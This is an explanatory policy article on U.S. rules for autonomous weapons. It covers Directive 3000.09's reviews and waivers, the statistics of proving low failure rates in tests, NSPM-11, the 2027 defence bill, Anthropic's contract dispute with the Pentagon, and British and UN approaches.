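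Approval covers a particular weapon for a particular use. If the Army later wanted to use the munition against fuel trucks, or in cities instead of deserts, the change could put it outside the original approval. So could a substantial change to the algorithms or to the enemy's expected countermeasures. The Army would then have to repeat both reviews. It is hard to decide which changes are "substantial" when the software changes every few weeks, and the directive provides no measure.

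### Exemptions and waivers

The Army could avoid the senior reviews by having an operator select each launcher as a target, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The exemption depends on intended use, so a munition whose hardware could select its own targets would still qualify if it had no mode meant for that. A software update could later add such a mode, which is one reason to require signatures from several authorities for updates. The directive would treat the updated munition as a modification that needs review.

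Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against *materiel targets*, meaning equipment such as missiles and aircraft, in fast or massed attacks. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably qualify, and two such batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The exemption makes sense because these attacks are urgent, but it doesn't imply that the weapons rarely make mistakes. They still need testing and a legal review.

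The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent need or say when a waiver expires. The waiver clause covers only the senior reviews. The rules on testing and the military departments' duty to arrange legal reviews are elsewhere in the directive, so on a plain reading both would still apply to a weapon with a waiver.

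The 2026 defence act added a requirement to report waivers to Congress. LawAI, a research institute, lists this requirement among the act's most important AI provisions. The reports let lawmakers ask why a weapon skipped review and notice if waivers become routine, but they don't give Congress a veto.

### What tests can prove

The directive requires the military to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but doesn't give a number. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee research to establish minimum thresholds. Until someone sets a threshold, testers can report how often a weapon failed but can't show that it passed.

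A test with no failures proves less than it seems to. If the munition attacks the wrong object with probability p in each trial, the chance that it makes no such mistake in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers can't say from these trials that the failure rate is zero, or even as low as one in a thousand.

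The last column below applies each limit to 13,000 strikes, roughly the number of targets American forces hit in the Iran campaign. Most of those strikes did not involve autonomous weapons, so the figure is only a measure of scale.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in 13,000 strikes at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 1,240 |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 130 |
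| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 13 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | Fewer than 1 |

Patriot batteries shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Testers would need about 60,000 trials without a friendly shootdown to show, before fielding, that a system would do no worse.

If the munition makes a single mistake in 300 trials, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the Army would need about 470 trials in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 1%. If testers fix the fault, they should not discard the failed trial and count the other 299 as clean, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

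Manufacturers can also get a clean record by luck. A munition with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If ten manufacturers each submitted a munition with that failure rate, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one got a clean record. The chance is the same if one manufacturer takes the test ten times and reports only the best result, so testers have to record every attempt.

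### What counts as a trial

The formula works only if the munition could make the mistake being tested for in every trial. Suppose 300 test flights include launchers, but only 30 include a bus. The other 270 provide no evidence about whether the munition attacks buses. The upper limit for that mistake must be calculated from the 30 flights, which gives 9.5%, even though the report may truthfully record 300 flights without a wrongful attack.

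Trials also have to be independent. If the Army flies 30 trials at each of ten sites, and the terrain alone determines whether the munition fails, the 300 flights count as only ten trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 26%. The dependence is usually weaker. Statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials at each site and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 flights are equivalent to about 77 independent ones and the limit is about 4%.

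Most importantly, the tests must resemble actual use. A munition that fails in 0.1% of desert encounters has a 74% chance of passing 300 desert trials without a mistake. It could still attack the wrong object in one of every five urban encounters, and more desert trials would not reveal this. Testers need a separate result for each environment in which the Army plans to use the munition, and approval should cover only those environments.

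A weapon's failure rate is harder to estimate from tests because an enemy chooses the conditions after the tests are over. Red teams can search beforehand for situations in which the weapon fails. Finding none is encouraging but doesn't establish a failure rate, because a red team's attempts aren't a random sample of the tricks an enemy might use.

Simulation makes it practical to run very large numbers of trials. A million simulated encounters without a failure would put an upper bound of about three in a million on the failure rate in simulation. But if 1% of real encounters involve something the simulator doesn't represent, such as an unfamiliar kind of trailer, the munition might fail in all of them. The real failure rate could then be about 1%, and running more simulations would not reduce it. Simulated trials are best for finding faults and choosing which cases to test in live flights.

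Once the munition is in service, the Department of Defense requires further testing to confirm that changes have not weakened critical safety features. Testers also look for new *operating states*, such as a search mode that an update has added. Changes to how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system. These rules work well for conventional software, but a retrained neural network can keep the same operating states and still confuse objects it used to tell apart. Testers should therefore repeat at least the trials for the most harmful mistakes.

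### NSPM-11 and the pending directive

Directive 3000.09, which is behind these reviews, may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the military and other national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive and barred suppliers from disabling or altering AI systems that the government relies on.

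The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version and nobody outside the government can say what has changed. If the department has adopted a new text without publishing it, Congress should know, because the 2024 defence act requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days.

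In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. There is a good case for that, because the distinction between weapons that select targets and weapons whose operators select them is still useful, and engineers and lawyers have worked with it for years. The more serious gap is that the directive requires senior review for a munition that picks one radar but not for a system that proposes a thousand targets a day to human officers.

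The Pentagon could also use a rewrite to change the safeguards while keeping the definitions. It could add exemptions, let officials delegate their approvals, or allow the first review to cover a whole family of weapons. Any of these changes might be defensible for cheap drones that engineers update every month, but people outside the programme would check less often whether the weapon works.

The bar on suppliers addresses a real danger, because a commander can't safely rely on a targeting system that a company might switch off during a battle for commercial, political or ethical reasons. But suppliers also alter systems to repair them. If a company finds that its model has begun to misidentify ambulances, it is safest for the company to report the fault at once and for the military to decide whether to install a correction or suspend the system. Commanders would be worse off if the bar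 discouraged companies from reporting such faults.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may write its own rules into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the AI weapon provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the provisions also draw on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

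The House took a lighter approach. The table compares the Senate committee's provisions, as Liang describes them, with those in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May.

| Subject | Senate committee | House subcommittee text |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Would put its review process into law | Would have the Pentagon update it within a year |
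| Human control | Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene and end an engagement, with a fail-safe that restores manual control. | The Pentagon must write "realistic and combat-effective" rules on intervention and override. |
| Records | Systems must keep target selection data and logic. | The Pentagon must set "appropriate" rules on auditing and accountability. |
| Failures | A repository would hold data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. | A reporting programme would track and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities. |
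| Nuclear weapons | AI may not be used for a decision to launch or detonate one. | The section on autonomous weapons has no such rule. |

Putting the review process into law would make it much harder to weaken, because an administration can rewrite or waive a directive on its own but needs Congress to change a statute. But a law can become outdated as weapons change. The House approach is more flexible, although a secretary who wanted few restrictions could satisfy it with a very permissive policy.

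The House text covers more. It would require rules for AI that supports operational planning, develops targets, matches weapons to targets or recommends engagements, all of which the current directive omits. The Pentagon would have to sort systems by their autonomy, the human role and the consequences of error, then set approval and testing requirements for each category. The Pentagon would also report to Congress twice a year through 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

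The Senate's supervision rule doesn't make clear whether the Army's munition would comply. An operator can't supervise the munition after jamming cuts the link, but the rule may require only that the design allow supervision while the link works. The HALO Act addresses lost links directly, and the Senate's text would be clearer if it did too.

The nuclear ban is also narrow. It would stop AI from making the launch decision but not from choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. It also would not stop a president from launching because of a false warning from an AI system, since the president would still be making the decision personally. But it would set a firm limit that any later law would have to repeal openly.

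The repository may be the most useful provision for testing. Casualty reports would not record failures that end in a near miss, such as when an operator cancels an attack on a bus at the last moment. If 50 units using the same munition each had one near miss, each unit might dismiss its own as a fluke, but a central office would see all 50 reports. Units would have to report honestly, which they are more likely to do if reports don't lead to punishment.

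The Senate text would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports. The office would then have enough people to check plans and reports but would struggle to oversee thousands of realistic trials.

Another part of the House text would set a goal of putting new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, after security testing. The goal applies to services that many parts of the department use, not to the software for a single weapon. But if staff began using such a model to recommend targets, testers would have to run ten live trials a day to complete 300 in 30 days, and 100 a day to complete 3,000.

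### Where the bill stands

The full House passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, but the Senate never got beyond its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate vote to take up the bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46. The motion needed 60 votes under Senate rules.

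Negotiators from both chambers have since worked on a compromise. A combined bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

The committee votes do not reliably predict which provisions remain after such negotiations. Anadolu's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan* reports that negotiators were expected to remove a defence technology programme with Israel even though it appeared in both chambers' bills. The Senate's rules for AI weapons had less support, since the House never adopted them in the same form. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits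 in the final act.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits in its contract or train them into the model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion.

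On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant *supply-chain risk*, a legal label that lets the government exclude a product. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

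Anthropic defended its limit on weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei said current models were not dependable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons in the future. The company also worried about surveillance, because AI could assemble scattered personal data into a detailed picture of almost anyone in ways that existing law does not clearly forbid. In court, it argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the Constitution.

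The Pentagon's case was about who has authority over military operations. The military already has to obey the law, and elected leaders and the officers under them answer for how it fights. If a supplier could add its own conditions, a commander might have to ask the company's lawyers in the middle of an operation what it meant by "autonomous warfare". The department also had to consider whether a company that objected to an operation might interfere with the software behind it. NSPM-11 later addressed this concern with a ban on disabling or altering systems.

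American forces were using Claude in the Iran campaign, which began the day after Hegseth's deadline. This dependence shows why the military would fear losing the model during a war. But it would have been odd for the department to keep using Claude in combat and allow up to six months for its removal if it had believed the model posed an immediate danger.

The department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors presented a risk covered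 by a 2018 procurement law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. In practice the Pentagon has won the more important point for now, since the surviving designation also restricts contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. The appeals court decided that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds under one statute to exclude a product. It did not decide whether the company's limits were wise or whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

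### Who should set a model's limits?

A supplier usually knows best how its model fails, because it has seen the training data, run the most tests and watched customers use the model for other work. This is a good reason to let the supplier state the conditions in which the model is reliable, as a manufacturer states how much weight a crane can lift. If Anthropic says its model is unfit to select targets, a buyer who ignores the warning should have to produce evidence that the model is fit.

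Suppliers are less suited to deciding what a country may do in war. They are unelected, they rarely see classified operations, and their limits can change when their owners or finances change. If a supplier bans a use, the Pentagon can also switch to one that allows it, and the limit then disappears without any public decision.

"Any lawful use" sets the outer boundary at whatever the law allows, but states still disagree about how much human control the law requires, so the phrase settles little in the most disputed cases. It also doesn't establish that a model works. The software proposed for an attack may make too many mistakes to carry it out, even if the attack is lawful in principle.

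Commanders are the right people to set limits for a mission because they know where friendly troops and civilians are and can tighten the rules of engagement within hours. But they are under pressure to win the current battle and can't test a model thoroughly in the field, so someone else has to set limits on a whole kind of weapon.

A legislature has the best claim to set that kind of limit because it can make rules public, apply them to every supplier and keep them in force when a new secretary takes office. But it is slow, as the 2027 bill shows, and legislators tend to agree on phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" without deciding what level is appropriate.

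It is probably best for Congress to fix a few prohibitions and require evidence from testing, for the Pentagon to turn those duties into standards for each type of weapon, and for commanders to set the limits for each mission. A supplier should be free to decline a sale or state a limit in its contract before the military depends on its model. Once the model is part of an operation, the supplier should report faults but should not be able to disable it. Likewise, the buyer needs to know about and test the model's refusals before deployment, whoever chose them.

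This arrangement works badly if Congress does nothing. Only contracts contained the limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in the form Anthropic wanted, so removing those limits left a gap that no statute filled. The gap is a stronger argument for legislation than for letting companies fill it permanently.

### Britain's rules

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, which requires it to carry out the legal reviews that the United States does as a matter of policy. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, does not rule out AI in weapons, but it rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

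This may differ little in practice from the American directive, although it sounds stricter because the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon outright. The British term "context-appropriate" leaves as much room for interpretation as the American "appropriate". British policy also accepts that people can sometimes exercise control by setting a system's operating limits in advance instead of watching it in real time. The Army's munition might therefore be acceptable in Britain if its operators restricted it to a small area with few civilians.

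The United States names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and lists what they must verify, so Congress can ask whether they did. Britain's 2024 rules on dependable AI require parts of the Ministry of Defence to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. These rules cover military AI in general, including software that only advises. Combining the two approaches would be better than either alone, with named officials approving weapons and some review of the software that recommends targets.

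### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, but have not reached a binding agreement. A group of government experts has worked on a draft under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law. States would regulate the rest through limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with training and legal review.

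Under its mandate, the group had to finish before the convention's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Supporters of a treaty have therefore also used the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2025 a large majority there called for completing the draft with a view to negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against. Assembly resolutions do not bind states. A majority could still use the Assembly to start separate treaty talks, as states did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons might stay out.

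One of the main disputes is about wording. Many states want the text to require human control, whereas the United States has preferred "judgement", which a commander can exercise before launch. For the Army's munition, the choice of word could decide whether a person must be able to intervene during the search or only has to set sound limits beforehand.

Even states that agreed on a treaty's wording would struggle to check each other's compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an update could make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous after the inspectors leave. Governments are also unlikely to show a rival code that would reveal how to deceive their weapons. A treaty would probably have to rely on each state's own weapons reviews, perhaps with a duty to describe publicly how it conducts them and what testing standard it requires.
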